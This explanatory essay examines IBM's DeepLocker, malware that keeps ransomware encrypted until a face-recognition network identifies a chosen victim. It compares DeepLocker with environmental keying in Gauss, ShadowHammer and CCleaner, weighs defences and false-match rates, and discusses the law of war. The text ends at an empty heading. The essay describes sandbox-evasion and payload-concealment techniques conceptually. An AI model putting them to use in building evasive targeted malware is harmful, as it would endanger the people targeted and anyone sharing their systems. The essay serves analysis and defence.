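# IBM's DeepLocker and the argument that AI makes malware more precisely targeted

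## What IBM demonstrated in 2018 and what it claimed

DeepLocker is experimental malware (software designed to do harm) that three researchers at IBM built and presented in August 2018 at Black Hat USA, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. Its harmful part stays encrypted, and so cannot run, until a neural network (a program that learns from examples to recognize patterns) recognizes the intended victim. In the demonstration, the network recognized a face. IBM presented DeepLocker as a sign that attacks were moving towards malware that could reach a great many computers and harm only the one its makers had picked.

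A malicious program's payload is the part that does the harm. In ransomware, the payload encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. Attackers often hide a payload inside an ordinary-looking program, which IBM calls the carrier application. They may also add a trigger, a condition that must be met before the payload runs. The condition can be as simple as a date.

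Defenders can study a suspicious program's code, which is called reverse engineering, or run the program on an isolated computer, called a sandbox, and watch what it does. Malware with a trigger can look harmless in a sandbox because its payload runs only when the trigger's condition is met. Encrypting the payload hinders reverse engineering, since analysts can't read it until they find the key.

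### Hiding and analysis before DeepLocker

The day before the talk, IBM published *DeepLocker: How AI Can Power a Stealthy New Breed of Malware* on its security blog. In the post, Marc Stoecklin, who managed the research group behind DeepLocker, described the project as part of a contest between malware authors and analysts that had lasted about thirty years.

Early antivirus programs compared files with signatures, which are fixed patterns from known viruses. According to IBM, virus writers responded in the late 1980s and early 1990s with code that changed its appearance, and the antivirus industry then built tools that could work out the purpose of disguised code. During the 1990s, attackers began to encrypt the payload so that it was readable only in the computer's memory, shortly before it ran. Because a program has to decrypt its payload to run it, defenders responded with the sandbox,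 an isolated environment where the program could do so safely.

Malware writers of the 2000s tried to evade sandboxes by having their programs check for signs of a virtual machine (a simulated computer, the usual basis of a sandbox) or of analysis tools, and stop if they found any. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how attackers steer malware remotely and how defenders detect it, says such checks are known as "red pills". It also describes malware that runs its payload only when a trigger fires, and malware that stalls by running innocuous code first on every machine, so that an automated analysis may end before the harm begins. IBM cited a May 2018 study that found evasive techniques, to varying extents, in 98 percent of malware samples.

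The latest step in IBM's history of malware was the targeted attack. In this kind of attack, a small first program inspects the machine, including its user names and running security software, and fetches the real malware only if the machine passes these checks. IBM's example was Stuxnet, a worm programmed to attack one manufacturer's industrial control systems.

Stoecklin argued that all of this malware had a trigger that a skilled analyst could find in the code, the configuration files or the network traffic. For example, if a program compares the machine's user name with a list, an analyst who finds the list can tell whom the attacker is targeting. IBM therefore claimed novelty for concealing the trigger, not for triggers or targeting themselves. The post does not mention an older technique for concealing triggers, environmental keying, in which attackers encrypt the payload so that the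 key can be derived only from data present at the target.

### The demonstration

Stoecklin gave the talk on the afternoon of 9 August with Dhilung Kirat and Jiyong Jang, research scientists in his group at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. In *DeepLocker* (2018), the abstract of the talk, Kirat and Jang had announced that the demonstration would use a well-known piece of ransomware, and it used WannaCry. In *How hackers can use AI to hide their malware and target you*, Dickson cites WannaCry and NotPetya, whose 2017 outbreaks infected hundreds of thousands of computers in a very short time, as the model of indiscriminate malware.

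The carrier application was a video-conferencing program. The Reuters report *New genre of artificial intelligence programs take computer hacking to another level* (Menn, 2018) describes it as hacked and adds that the team worked from publicly available photos of a sample target. An attacker in the same position would need only public material from the victim.

Kirat explained in eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat* that the researchers wrote custom code and trained the recognition model beforehand. When a user opened the program, it secretly passed webcam snapshots to the model. For anyone but the target, the program worked as usual. When the webcam captured the target's face, the program used it to derive the key that unlocked the WannaCry ransomware, which then ran.

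Malware often contacts a server its operators control to collect instructions or the payload itself, and security tools can spot the unusual connection. DeepLocker did not need such a connection, because everything it required was inside the carrier application, Stoecklin told eWEEK. Kirat added that many legitimate programs already contain machine-learning models, so one would not look odd in itself.

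SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology* and *Deeplocker* (2018), a comment by the antivirus company G DATA, both describe a demonstration with WannaCry as the payload and facial recognition of one particular person as the trigger. IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018) mentions a much wider range of possible triggers, such as visual and audio attributes, geolocation and "system-level features", which would include the presence of a particular application on the machine. IBM told SecurityWeek that writing style could also be a trigger. A model could learn to recognize a journalist's prose and release the payload on a computer that held a concentration of documents in that style. IBM said that a few details, such as writing style, location and internet address, would together single out anyone in the world. Dickson pointed out that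 attackers could also target a group, such as people of a certain race or religion.

The demonstration also didn't deal with delivery. DeepLocker conceals malware, but somebody still has to get the carrier application onto the victim's computer. IBM suggested to SecurityWeek that this could be done "upstream" and cited CCleaner as a precedent. Attackers had tampered with that popular program at its source, and millions of users then downloaded the infected version. IBM argued that if the attackers had used DeepLocker, only their intended targets would have been harmed.

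### AI as a tool and AI inside the malware

In an AI-aided attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool, for instance to find the valuable machines in a network and the shortest path to them. In an AI-embedded attack, the AI is part of the malware. *A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* (2021), a paper on network defence that uses both terms, gives DeepLocker as an example of an AI-embedded attack. Its other example is a kind of botnet, a network of hijacked computers, in which neural networks set up a covert channel between the machines and their operator.

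The difference affects what DeepLocker can be evidence of. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the attachment may contain no AI, and analysts can analyze it with their usual methods. DeepLocker, however, cannot release its payload without its neural network. IBM's blog post refers mostly to "AI-powered" attacks, a phrase that covers both cases, and describes them as autonomous and adaptive, with new scale and speed. DeepLocker is a poor illustration of these qualities because its model only recognizes a target, which it learned to do before anyone ran the program. It does not plan a route through a network or change tactics when it meets a defence.

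### IBM's claims

Around this one demonstration IBM made several claims, and they rest on very different amounts of evidence.

1. The trigger is "almost impossible to reverse engineer". IBM describes three layers of concealment. An analyst who has only the model cannot easily tell what class of thing it looks for (faces, or some other visual clue), which member of that class it will accept, or what the payload will do once unlocked. The reasoning is that nobody can try every possible input to a neural network. This is an argument from the nature of such networks. IBM's post reports no trial in which outside analysts attempted to recover the target and failed. The wording also has a limit built into it, since IBM speaks of the AI model "alone", whereas an analyst who catches the malware will normally have the rest of the carrier application too, including the code that feeds the model.

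2. The attack resembles a sniper's shot, in contrast to the "spray and pray" of traditional malware. Here the demonstration does offer direct support, on a small scale: the ransomware ran for the chosen face. How often the model would take a stranger for the target is another matter, and IBM's post gives no figure for it. The comparison is also only about the payload. The carrier application may sit on the computers of any number of people in whom the attacker has no interest. Stoecklin told Dickson that he did not, for the moment, see such malware as a threat to the general public, and that attackers would most likely use it against "high value" targets.

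3. DeepLocker could infect millions of systems without anyone detecting it. IBM asked its readers to imagine a video-conferencing program that millions of people download, and the number comes from that thought experiment. The evidence behind "without detection" is somewhat better. IBM stated that antivirus engines and sandboxes failed to flag the camouflaged WannaCry, and promised to show this live. But its post names no products and gives no counts. A program that passes a set of scanners in a laboratory has also not yet survived months on a great many machines, with users, administrators and security companies all in a position to notice something.

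4. The technique is within reach of attackers who are not states. Highly targeted malware had until then been largely the business of governments, and Stoecklin wrote that DeepLocker, by contrast, was "feasible in the civilian and commercial realms". He based this on the ingredients, all of which were to hand: open-source AI tools and evasion techniques already in use. Menn drew the same conclusion, that precision like Stuxnet's could be available to people with far fewer resources than a national government. The demonstration bears this out for the recognizing and the hiding. It is weaker support for the attack as a whole. The builders were three researchers with doctorates in a corporate laboratory, and they did not have to break into a software company to distribute their work, which may well be the harder part.

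5. Such attacks were coming "very soon". The post calls it "only a matter of time", and to Reuters Stoecklin gave something like a date: "we will see it two or three years from now", which means 2020 or 2021. He admitted freely that IBM had seen nothing like DeepLocker in actual use. He also said that it might have happened already, and that if it had, the attacks would be extremely hard to detect.

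IBM predicted that defenders would find such malware by about 2021, but also suggested that it might already be out there, too well hidden for anyone to find. Finding none by then would disprove the prediction but not the suggestion, since well-hidden malware would also go unfound. Not everyone at IBM remained so confident. Around 2024, Ruben Boonen of the company's X-Force security unit told Kosinski, in *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*, that he had seen no demonstration of AI enabling something that was impossible without it.

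### Why IBM built it

IBM said the talk aimed to raise awareness that such threats were coming, show that attackers could already build malware that gets past common defences, and suggest countermeasures. Stoecklin compared the work to medicine, where researchers have to examine a virus before they can make a vaccine. The company told eWEEK that it wanted organizations to think about how attackers might use AI, not to spread fear about it. *Dhilung Kirat*, an IBM staff biography, describes the project as a study of how people might misuse and weaponize AI.

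The same biography credits Kirat with leading the research behind Watson for Cyber Security, an IBM product that applies AI to defence. The group that warned of AI in malware was thus also developing AI against malware, and the first remedy in IBM's post is to use AI in detectors. IBM's account of how urgent the danger was therefore needs independent evidence, though this overlap gives no reason to doubt that the demonstration worked.

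Some of the other advice had little to do with AI. IBM recommended monitoring how applications behave across many users' devices and raising an alarm when a new one does something unexpected, such as opening sensitive files. It had also developed a decoy file system that could lure malware into attacking fake files instead of real ones. Stoecklin suggested that ordinary users deny camera and microphone access to any application that doesn't need it. This would not have helped the victim in the demonstration, because a video-conferencing program needs the camera.

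## How recognizing a victim can hide the target and the attack

DeepLocker encrypts its payload with a key that only the victim can supply, and it uses a neural network to make that key from the victim's face. Encrypting a payload with a key supplied by the victim is a technique twenty years older than DeepLocker, and real malware was using it at least six years before IBM's talk. This encryption provides most of the concealment that IBM described. The network mainly lets things like faces serve as keys.

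### Readable checks, hashes and keys

Suppose an attacker wants a payload to run only on a computer called "accounts-7". The simplest trigger is a readable check that compares the computer's name with "accounts-7". An analyst who opens the program finds the name and learns the target. The payload is in the same file, so the analyst can study that too.

A hash can hide the name. A hash function turns any piece of data into a string of fixed length, called the data's hash. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. To protect passwords, Unix computers store only the hash of each password and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types. Malware can likewise carry the hash of "accounts-7" instead of the name, so that an analyst can't simply read off the target. But the check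 only decides whether the payload runs, so an analyst can skip it and read the payload.

With environmental keying, the attacker encrypts the payload with a key made from the target computer's name, "accounts-7", and leaves both the name and the key out of the program. On every computer it reaches, the program makes a key from the local name and tries to decrypt the payload with it. Only the key made on accounts-7 works. An analyst can no longer reach the payload by skipping the name check, because the key isn't in the file.

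Riordan and Schneier set out several versions of this method in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (1998). They mainly had in mind mobile agents, which are programs that travel between computers to do tasks for their owner. Anyone along the way can take these programs apart. In one example, an inventor wants to search a patent database for "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing the idea to the database's owner. Her program carries a hash of the phrase and hashes every five-word sequence in the database until one matches. The database's owner can learn the idea from her program only if the database already contains it.

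They also described a malicious use, which they called a "directed virus". The attacker makes the key from the name of one machine inside a company. Wherever the virus lands, it requests the names of the machines on the local network and hashes each one. Someone who examines the virus without knowing where it is meant to run can't find out what its special instructions are.

This method is vulnerable to a dictionary attack, in which an analyst tries every plausible value until one works. Machine names often follow a pattern, which makes them easier to guess. Riordan and Schneier replied that a key could depend on several names at once. To illustrate, a network of 100 machines has a million ordered sets of three names, and a program can try them all quickly. An analyst who doesn't know the network and must choose from a billion names across the internet faces 10^27 sets.

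Riordan and Schneier conceded that anyone who has both the program and its "activation environment", the surroundings in which it can make its key, will learn everything. They added that this is often not a problem for the program's author. The concealment therefore works much better against some analysts than others. An antivirus company that receives a sample from a stranger doesn't know the right surroundings, but the victim's own security staff work in them every day.

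### Gauss

The best-known real case is Gauss, espionage malware that the Russian security company Kaspersky made public in 2012. Kaspersky (2012) called it a state-sponsored toolkit for stealing browser passwords, online banking credentials and details of infected machines. The company had counted more than 2,500 infections since late May of that year, mostly in the Middle East. Its analysts worked out Gauss's main functions but could not decrypt a payload that the malware spread on USB sticks.

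The analysts knew where the key came from. *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, an appeal on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, explains that the malware collects the locations where Windows looks for programs and the names of folders where programs are installed. It combines these in pairs and hashes each pair 10,000 times. If the result matches a stored value, the malware uses the same pair to make the key. The analysts also had a clue to the target, because one of the folder names has to begin with an unusual character, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the symbol "~". They tried millions of combinations without success, then published the technical details and asked cryptographers and mathematicians to help.

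In December 2012 Kaspersky recruited the author of Hashcat, a password-guessing program, who wrote a tool for Gauss. Goodin (2013), in *Puzzle box*, reported that the tool made 489,000 guesses a second. Such tools can make billions of guesses a second against ordinary hashes of the same type, but Gauss repeats the hash 10,000 times, which slows every guess.

Even so, the main obstacle was probably that the analysts lacked the right list, rather than computing power. At that speed the tool can try about 42 billion guesses a day, enough to cover every pairing of 200,000 locations with 200,000 folder names. The cryptographer Karsten Nohl told Goodin that the names of Windows programs in certain languages should be a relatively small set, but that nobody has a complete list.

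The payload was still locked when Goodin wrote in March 2013. In April 2020, abc882 (2020) asked on Hashcat's forum, in *What ever happened with Gauss?*, whether anyone had cracked it. As of December 2026, more than fourteen years after Kaspersky's appeal, nobody seems to have published a solution.

Kaspersky's analysts could only make inferences from outside the encrypted payload. Aleks Gostev noted that it was large enough to contain code for sabotage. His colleague Schouwenberg warned in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that even a cracked key might never reveal which configuration the attackers were after. That would be true if someone broke the encryption directly, but someone who guessed the right pair of names would at least know those names.

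Gauss, which has no neural network, is a counterexample to IBM's claim that skilled analysts could expose the triggers of all earlier targeted malware. Analysts found what kind of data triggered Gauss's payload, but not the specific value required or the payload's purpose.

Attackers have also tied malware to a specific machine without using a neural network. In *The First Step Towards Modeling Unbreakable Malware*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2020) mention BIOLOAD, in which the hacking group FIN7 used the victim's computer name and a hash to conceal the malware's purpose.

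GPUGate, malware that the security company Arctic Wolf discovered in August 2025, appears to use environmental keying, but its protection is much weaker. The attackers bought Google advertisements that led people looking for GitHub Desktop, a tool for programmers, to a fake installer. According to Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* (2025), the installer unlocks its payload only on a computer with a real graphics card, which many sandboxes don't have. But the file contains both the correct key and a false one, which Arctic Wolf's analysts found in the code, and the program chooses between them after checking the card. Analysts can read this check, and a great many ordinary computers would pass it.

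### What the neural network adds

The methods in Gauss and BIOLOAD need data that is exactly the same every time, such as a file name. Two photographs of one person's face differ in lighting, angle and expression, so their hashes are unrelated, and a key made by hashing one photograph could not be reproduced from another. Riordan and Schneier had described a key that can be derived when, say, any three of five expected observations are present, but each of those observations still had to match exactly.

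Developers can train a neural network to produce nearly the same output for different pictures of the same face. Rounding the output can remove the small differences that remain, producing a key that stays the same across many views of one person. This lets an attacker use a face for environmental keying, and in principle a voice or writing style.

IBM's post gives no figures for how stable DeepLocker's key was. The closest published measurement comes from Ji and colleagues, who built an imitation that targeted the actor Tom Cruise. Of 1,317 photographs of him, 98.5 percent produced the same key, and none of 1,757 other pictures did. This is good evidence that the idea works, but weaker evidence of its accuracy, because the paper does not report whether the network was trained on these photographs, and 1,757 pictures are too few to show how often it would mistake a stranger for the target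 among millions of users.

Gauss already had two of IBM's three layers of concealment, since it hid the individual target and the payload's purpose. Only the remaining layer, which hides the kind of target, depends on the neural network, and it is the easiest to remove. Analysts could see that Gauss was reading folder names. In IBM's demonstration, an analyst who looked beyond the model would see the video-conferencing program passing webcam pictures to it. The analyst still wouldn't know whether the model was looking for a face, an object or a room, but could rule out a voice or a computer name.

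There is more reason to trust a hash function to hide information than a neural network. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can work backwards from output to input, and other cryptographers spend years trying to break them. Engineers design face recognizers to recognize faces, not to hide whose face they recognize. IBM's argument that a network is very hard to decipher reflects how poorly people understood such networks in 2018, so better methods for interpreting them could weaken it.

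The network also doesn't seem to help much against antivirus software. Ji and colleagues hid existing malware in four ways. One version used a neural network, one used a simpler kind of image matching, and two made the key from text or a file. They submitted everything to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines. Of 72 engines, 57 flagged the original malware. Each disguised version set off just one engine out of about 70. The version with the neural network did no better than the others, which suggests that the encryption hid the malware from the engines.

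### Is it unbreakable?

Ji and colleagues call malware of this type "unbreakable" and claim that it would keep its purpose secret even if its code were public. Their tests don't establish this. They assumed that skilled human analysts might examine the malware, but the tests they report used antivirus engines, which check whether a file is malicious, not whom it is meant for.

Their main argument is that there are too many possible keys and targets to guess. The key is 128 bits long, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tried a trillion a second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. They then argue that guessing the target is at least as hard, because a system with that many possible keys must also have that many possible kinds of picture.

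That last step is wrong, at least for faces. There are only about eight billion living people, or roughly 2^33. A long key made from a face is like one made from a short password, because an attacker can guess the password instead of the key if that is easier. So a defender who suspects that the trigger is a face can try faces instead of 128-bit keys.

Suppose, for illustration, that a defender has ten photographs each of a million people and can show the model 100 photographs a second. Trying all ten million would take one machine 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Ten photographs per person is fairly generous. If each picture of the target had only an even chance of producing the key, independently of the others, all ten would fail about once in a thousand cases. The defender would know when a guess was right because the payload would decrypt.

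A defender could try smaller collections in minutes. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection, has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, according to Patel (2026). At the same assumed speed, trying them all would take a little over two minutes. A company that found the malware on its own network could start with photographs of its own staff because, as Riordan and Schneier concede, the victim already has the surroundings that unlock the payload. Trying ten photographs each of 10,000 employees would take about 17 minutes.

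The search can still fail in two ways:

- The defender may not know what kind of thing to try. If the trigger is a voice, a place or a combination of several things, a collection of faces is no use.
- The target may not be in the collection. A private person with few public photographs is harder to find than a politician. Gauss shows how serious this can be. Its analysts knew what kind of data they needed and had a fast tool for testing it, but nobody had the right names on a list.

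A defender who has tried ten million faces without a match still doesn't know whether the program is waiting for another face or for something that isn't a face. "Unbreakable" is too strong as a general claim, but a particular analyst may be unable to break a particular sample.

### What defenders can do

Defenders can stop the attack without recovering the key, because once the payload runs, it behaves like any other malware. Ransomware still has to encrypt files, and a spying program usually has to send out the data it collects. Ji and colleagues accept that tools which watch programs' behaviour and network traffic can catch their malware at this stage. But by then the payload is already running on the target's machine. When ordinary malware is caught this late, what defenders learn from the first victims still helps protect other people, but an attack on one person may have no later victims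 to protect.

Some signs appear earlier. A program searching for its target has to check repeatedly, and Ji and colleagues suggest watching for unusually frequent reading of files or images. They also suggest treating requests for a computer's name or user name as a warning sign, though this alone would probably cause many false alarms, since many legitimate programs request the same information.

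Camera use is similarly hard to judge, because a video-conferencing program has good reason to use the camera and may well pass the pictures to a neural network to blur the background. An analyst can learn more from what the program does with the network's output. There is an innocent explanation if the output goes into the picture on the screen, but much less of one if the program uses it to make a key for a block of encrypted data. In that case, the analyst can reasonably block the program without learning whom it was after.

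Analysts can also probe the network by running the program in a sandbox and showing it images of likely targets through a simulated camera. If an image unlocks the payload, the harm stays inside the sandbox. Riordan and Schneier had expected analysts to give a program false information about its surroundings, which they called "Cartesian deception". IBM also recommended deception, but for the broader purpose of misdirecting and deactivating attacks.

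Defenders can also use environmental keying. Riordan and Schneier pointed out that once an intrusion detection system is widely used, attackers can study it and learn what triggers it. They proposed encrypting parts of the detector so that only a real attack would supply the key. An attacker who took the detector apart beforehand would lack the key, as the analysts of Gauss did.

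## Does recognizing the victim make malware discriminate?

DeepLocker controls where its payload runs, but not how far the program carrying it spreads. The attack can be narrow if the attacker wants it to be and the recognizer rarely matches a stranger. But attackers had already picked out small numbers of machines among millions without a neural network. AI adds the ability to choose people by how they look, sound or write.

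The argument that AI makes malware more precise runs roughly as follows:

1. A trained recognizer can single out people, or groups of people, that a fixed check can't.
2. The payload runs only when the recognizer finds a match.
3. So the harm falls only on the intended victim.
4. Because the payload stays hidden everywhere else, attackers can distribute the malware widely without anyone catching them.
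5. So AI moves malware from indiscriminate attacks to narrow ones.

### The forecast of finely targeted attacks

Six months before IBM's talk, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would make attacks more "finely targeted". A fraudulent email written for one person works better than a generic one, but somebody has to research the victim and write it. Generic emails rarely succeed, and make money only because criminals send so many. If AI does the research and writing cheaply, they reasoned, attackers can send tailored emails in bulk. They can also select victims by wealth or political association on the same scale.

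Easier tailoring doesn't necessarily mean fewer victims, however. Brundage and colleagues also expected that attackers who could personalize messages en masse might "become less discriminate in their choice of targets", since more people would be worth attacking. In one of their invented scenarios, criminals use AI methods to find software flaws for ransomware called WannaLaugh, which infects hundreds of millions of devices and extorts 300 euros each from tens of millions of people. "Finely targeted" in this forecast mostly means that an attack fits its victim well, whereas IBM's comparison with a sniper also implies that everyone else is safe.

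### Selective infection and selective activation

Malware can be selective in two ways. Selective infection means it reaches only the intended machines. Selective activation means it may reach many machines but runs its payload only on the intended ones. DeepLocker offers only selective activation, and IBM's scenario of a video-conferencing program with millions of users assumes very wide infection.

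| Case | How far the malware spread | Where the harmful part ran | What selected the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 100,000 computers | An Iranian uranium enrichment plant | The exact configuration of the plant's equipment |
| NotPetya | Computers worldwide | Wherever it spread | Nothing that contained the harm |
| CCleaner | 2.27 million downloads | 40 computers received a second stage | The attackers, through a first stage that profiled each computer |
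| ShadowHammer | Possibly over a million computers | Computers on a list | Network-card addresses |
| DeepLocker | A demonstration only | The computer in front of one person | A neural network |

Stuxnet's makers worked on both kinds of selectivity. The security company Symantec found that a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, which slowed the spread. Even so, Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. It traced 12,000 infections across 1,800 network domains back to ten initial infections at five organizations. Symantec called the infections outside the target "collateral damage".

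Such infections cost money even when the payload never runs. Rowe, in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, estimates Stuxnet's collateral damage at $2.9 million, or about $29 for each computer in Symantec's count. Owners usually respond to any break-in by wiping the machine and reinstalling everything. A locked payload gives them more reason to do this, since they can't check that the malware was meant for somebody else.

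NotPetya had neither kind of selectivity, and though it was aimed at Ukraine, it did great harm in other countries. The White House blamed the Russian military for the attack, called it "reckless and indiscriminate" and put the damage in the billions of dollars. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Axios cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, but Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021) say in *Limiting Viral Spread* that most of it was elsewhere.

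The CCleaner attack, which IBM used to illustrate what DeepLocker could improve, had already confined its more serious stage to a tiny share of the people who received the infected program. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) reports that 2.27 million customers downloaded the program, but that the attackers installed a second stage on only 40 computers, or about one for every 57,000 downloads. All 40 were at high-tech and telecommunications companies. The first stage affected everyone, because it collected the computer's name and lists of its installed and running programs. DeepLocker could have made this collection unnecessary by recognizing the target on the computer itself.

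### Would a DeepLocker-style Stuxnet have escaped?

DeepLocker would not have kept Stuxnet from escaping. SecurityWeek claimed that if Stuxnet's payload had been inside DeepLocker, it would almost certainly "never have escaped and never been reverse-engineered". But Stuxnet escaped because it copied itself through USB sticks, shared folders and local networks, and DeepLocker doesn't restrict this copying. Stuxnet needed to spread this way because the computers used to program the plant's machinery were probably offline. The attackers could not have locked the copying code with a key that only the target could supply, because that code has to run on other machines to reach the target.

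Analysts noticed Stuxnet's copying code before its payload. In June 2010 the antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported that the malware spread through a flaw in Windows shortcut files. Symantec did not describe how it altered industrial controllers until August. The June discovery would have been just as likely if the payload had been locked.

It's more plausible that nobody would have reverse engineered Stuxnet's payload, as the example of Gauss suggests. But Stuxnet targeted a particular arrangement of equipment. Because that arrangement is exact data, ordinary environmental keying could have used it without a neural network.

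### How many strangers would set it off?

The malware can only be as selective as its recognizer is accurate. The relevant measure is the false match rate, the share of non-targets that the recognizer wrongly accepts. IBM's post doesn't give this rate, so the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a million people use the infected program and the false match rate is 1 in 10,000. The expected number of wrong activations is:

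1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

If malware reaches a million users, a recognizer that rejects 99.99 percent of strangers will still accept about 100 of them. If the real target is also among the users, about 100 of the 101 people harmed are strangers.

A second condition helps a great deal. Suppose the attacker also requires something that only 1 user in 1,000 shares, such as being in a certain town:

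1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.1

The chance of even one mistake is now only about one in ten. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two attributes are independent. The target's brother, for example, may both look like the target and live in the same town.

Repeated camera pictures increase the number of strangers who set off the payload. The calculation above treats 1 in 10,000 as the chance that a given stranger ever sets it off. If that is instead the chance for each picture, and every user gives the model 100 independent chances, about 1 percent of users, or nearly 10,000 people, will set it off at some point. In practice, successive pictures of one person are much alike, so a model that rejects the first will probably reject the next. The true figure would therefore be between 100 and 10,000, and it would grow as people changed their glasses, lighting or camera angle.

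Requiring an exact key reduces the number of strangers who trigger the payload. An ordinary face recognizer accepts any face that is similar enough to the target's. DeepLocker's payload decrypts only if the model's output gives exactly the right key, so a stranger who resembles the target may produce a wrong key, and the payload stays encrypted. The drawback for the attacker is that a bad picture of the real target may also produce a wrong key.

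Ji and colleagues tested 1,757 other pictures and none produced the key, but the test was too small to rule out many false matches among a million users. If the pictures were a random sample of strangers, the false match rate could still be as high as about 1 in 590 at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or about 1,700 people in a million.

### Harm beyond the recognized victim

Even a perfect face match doesn't confine the harm to one person, because ransomware encrypts a computer, which may hold other people's files. If the computer is a server, other organizations may depend on it. For example, an attack on a foreign ministry's mail server could also cut off a health ministry that uses it.

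IBM's choice of WannaCry as the payload makes the problem worse. WannaCry became notorious because it spread by itself from machine to machine. IBM does not say whether its researchers had removed that ability for the demonstration. If they hadn't, recognizing the chosen face would have released an indiscriminate worm, and the recognizer would not have controlled where it spread next.

Brundage and colleagues had imagined a physical version of this, in which a robot cleans a ministry's offices like any other cleaning robot until its camera detects the finance minister. It then approaches her, and a hidden bomb explodes and kills her. Although the robot recognizes the right person, the explosion also wounds the staff nearby.

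### ShadowHammer: choosing victims without AI

When IBM's researchers presented DeepLocker in August 2018, a similar, real attack was under way. Between June and November that year, attackers distributed a tampered version of ASUS Live Update, a program that comes with most ASUS computers. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that more than 57,000 Kaspersky users had installed it, and estimates that it may have affected over a million people worldwide.

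The attackers used no AI to pick their victims. Every network card has an address, usually unique, and the tampered program carried hashes of the attackers' target addresses. It hashed the addresses on each computer and compared the results with its list. If one matched, the program downloaded the next stage of the attack from a server. Otherwise, according to Kaspersky, it showed no network activity. Kaspersky (2019) extracted more than 600 targeted addresses from over 200 samples.

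The attackers also ran into false matches. One address on their list belonged to a virtual network card and was the same for everyone using a certain version of VMware. To avoid infecting the wrong people, they also required the address of the computer's real network card, much like the second attribute in the calculation above. Another address appears to be the same for all users of one model of Huawei modem. For this reason, Kaspersky's *ShadowHammer* warns that a list of some 600 addresses did not mean only 600 targets.

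This case supports the claim that selective activation helps attackers avoid notice. Kaspersky found the attack only in January 2019, after it had ended, and said that the program's silence on other machines made its odd behaviour almost impossible to discover. Valid ASUS digital signatures also helped hide it. But Reddit users were asking about strange ASUS updates as early as June 2018, and the more widely a program is distributed, the more people might notice something. This evidence necessarily leaves out attacks that nobody has found.

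ShadowHammer hid its targets much less well than DeepLocker would have. Kaspersky cracked all the hashes. A network-card address has 12 digits, each with 16 possible values, so there are about 280 trillion addresses. A machine that tried ten billion a second would try them all in about eight hours.

A face recognizer has two advantages over a list of network-card addresses. The ShadowHammer attackers had to know their victims' addresses, which people don't normally publish, whereas photographs of many people are easy to find. A face also still identifies someone who changes computers. A recognizer would therefore be useful against, say, a dissident whose face is well known but whose computer is not. If the attacker already has an employee's user name or email address, a fixed check for it would often be enough.

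Fixed checks can also pick out groups, though crudely. In related attacks through video games, Kaspersky found malware that stopped if the computer's language was set to Simplified Chinese or Russian. Kaminska and colleagues also quote the Swiss government's view from January 2020 that most cyber operations had been precise and targeted. Indiscriminate malware is therefore a misleading baseline for judging what AI changes, at least where states are concerned.

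### Precision is the attacker's choice

A recognizer lets an attacker choose a narrow target but doesn't require one. The same mechanism could respond to one face, to everyone of a certain ethnicity, or to any face at all. An attack on a large group might be precise, in that it rarely hits outsiders, and still harm many people.

Many criminals also have little reason to exclude anyone. A ransomware gang that can infect a million computers would lose most of its potential income by attacking only one. A narrow trigger makes more sense for spies, saboteurs and people with a grudge, or for extortionists who want to stay hidden until they reach one rich victim. Kaminska and colleagues argued in 2021 that most attackers didn't need AI because existing automation already served their purposes. The CCleaner and ShadowHammer attacks support this argument as it applies to choosing victims.

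### The law of war

States can have a legal duty to limit harm. The rule of distinction in the law of war requires the parties to an armed conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says this rule applies to cyber attacks and forbids indiscriminate ones.

A paper by Germany's foreign and defence ministries, quoted by Lukasz Olejnik, treats viruses designed to spread harm uncontrollably as unlawful. Malware may reach many civilian computers without breaking this rule if it harms only a chosen military target. On this view, selective activation can satisfy the rule, and Stuxnet's wide spread would not by itself have made it indiscriminate.

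Recognizing the victim makes malware discriminate only if the recognition works. CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, an exercise from NATO's cyber defence centre, describes hypothetical military malware that spreads by itself and has a restriction meant to keep it inactive on other systems. Its makers still expect a moderate likelihood that it will damage civilian computers too. Here, a recognizer's false match rate would matter legally as well as technically. A precise attack can also be unlawful because of whom it hits, for example if malware recognizes and harms only one journalist, since journalists are civilians.

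Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argued in 2017 that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. In their account, a weapon is discriminating if its users can direct it at chosen targets and it does little harm to anyone else. Meeting both conditions requires detailed knowledge of the target's surroundings. A face recognizer helps with the first condition, but doesn't identify who else relies on the victim's computer. In *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), CyberSecPolitics objected that an earlier version of the paper mixed up spying with attacks, and that its conclusions on stopping the spread of such weapons lacked historical support. These objections don't refute the paper's examples of targeted attacks.

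Kaminska and colleagues point out that the law of war did not cover NotPetya, because states did not treat it as a use of force. They propose a non-binding norm under which states would design all cyber operations to avoid indiscriminate damage. Investigators would check whether a state had complied by taking the malware apart afterwards. They could see, for instance, that Stuxnet's makers had tried to limit the harm and that NotPetya's had not.

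### Hidden targets and responsibility

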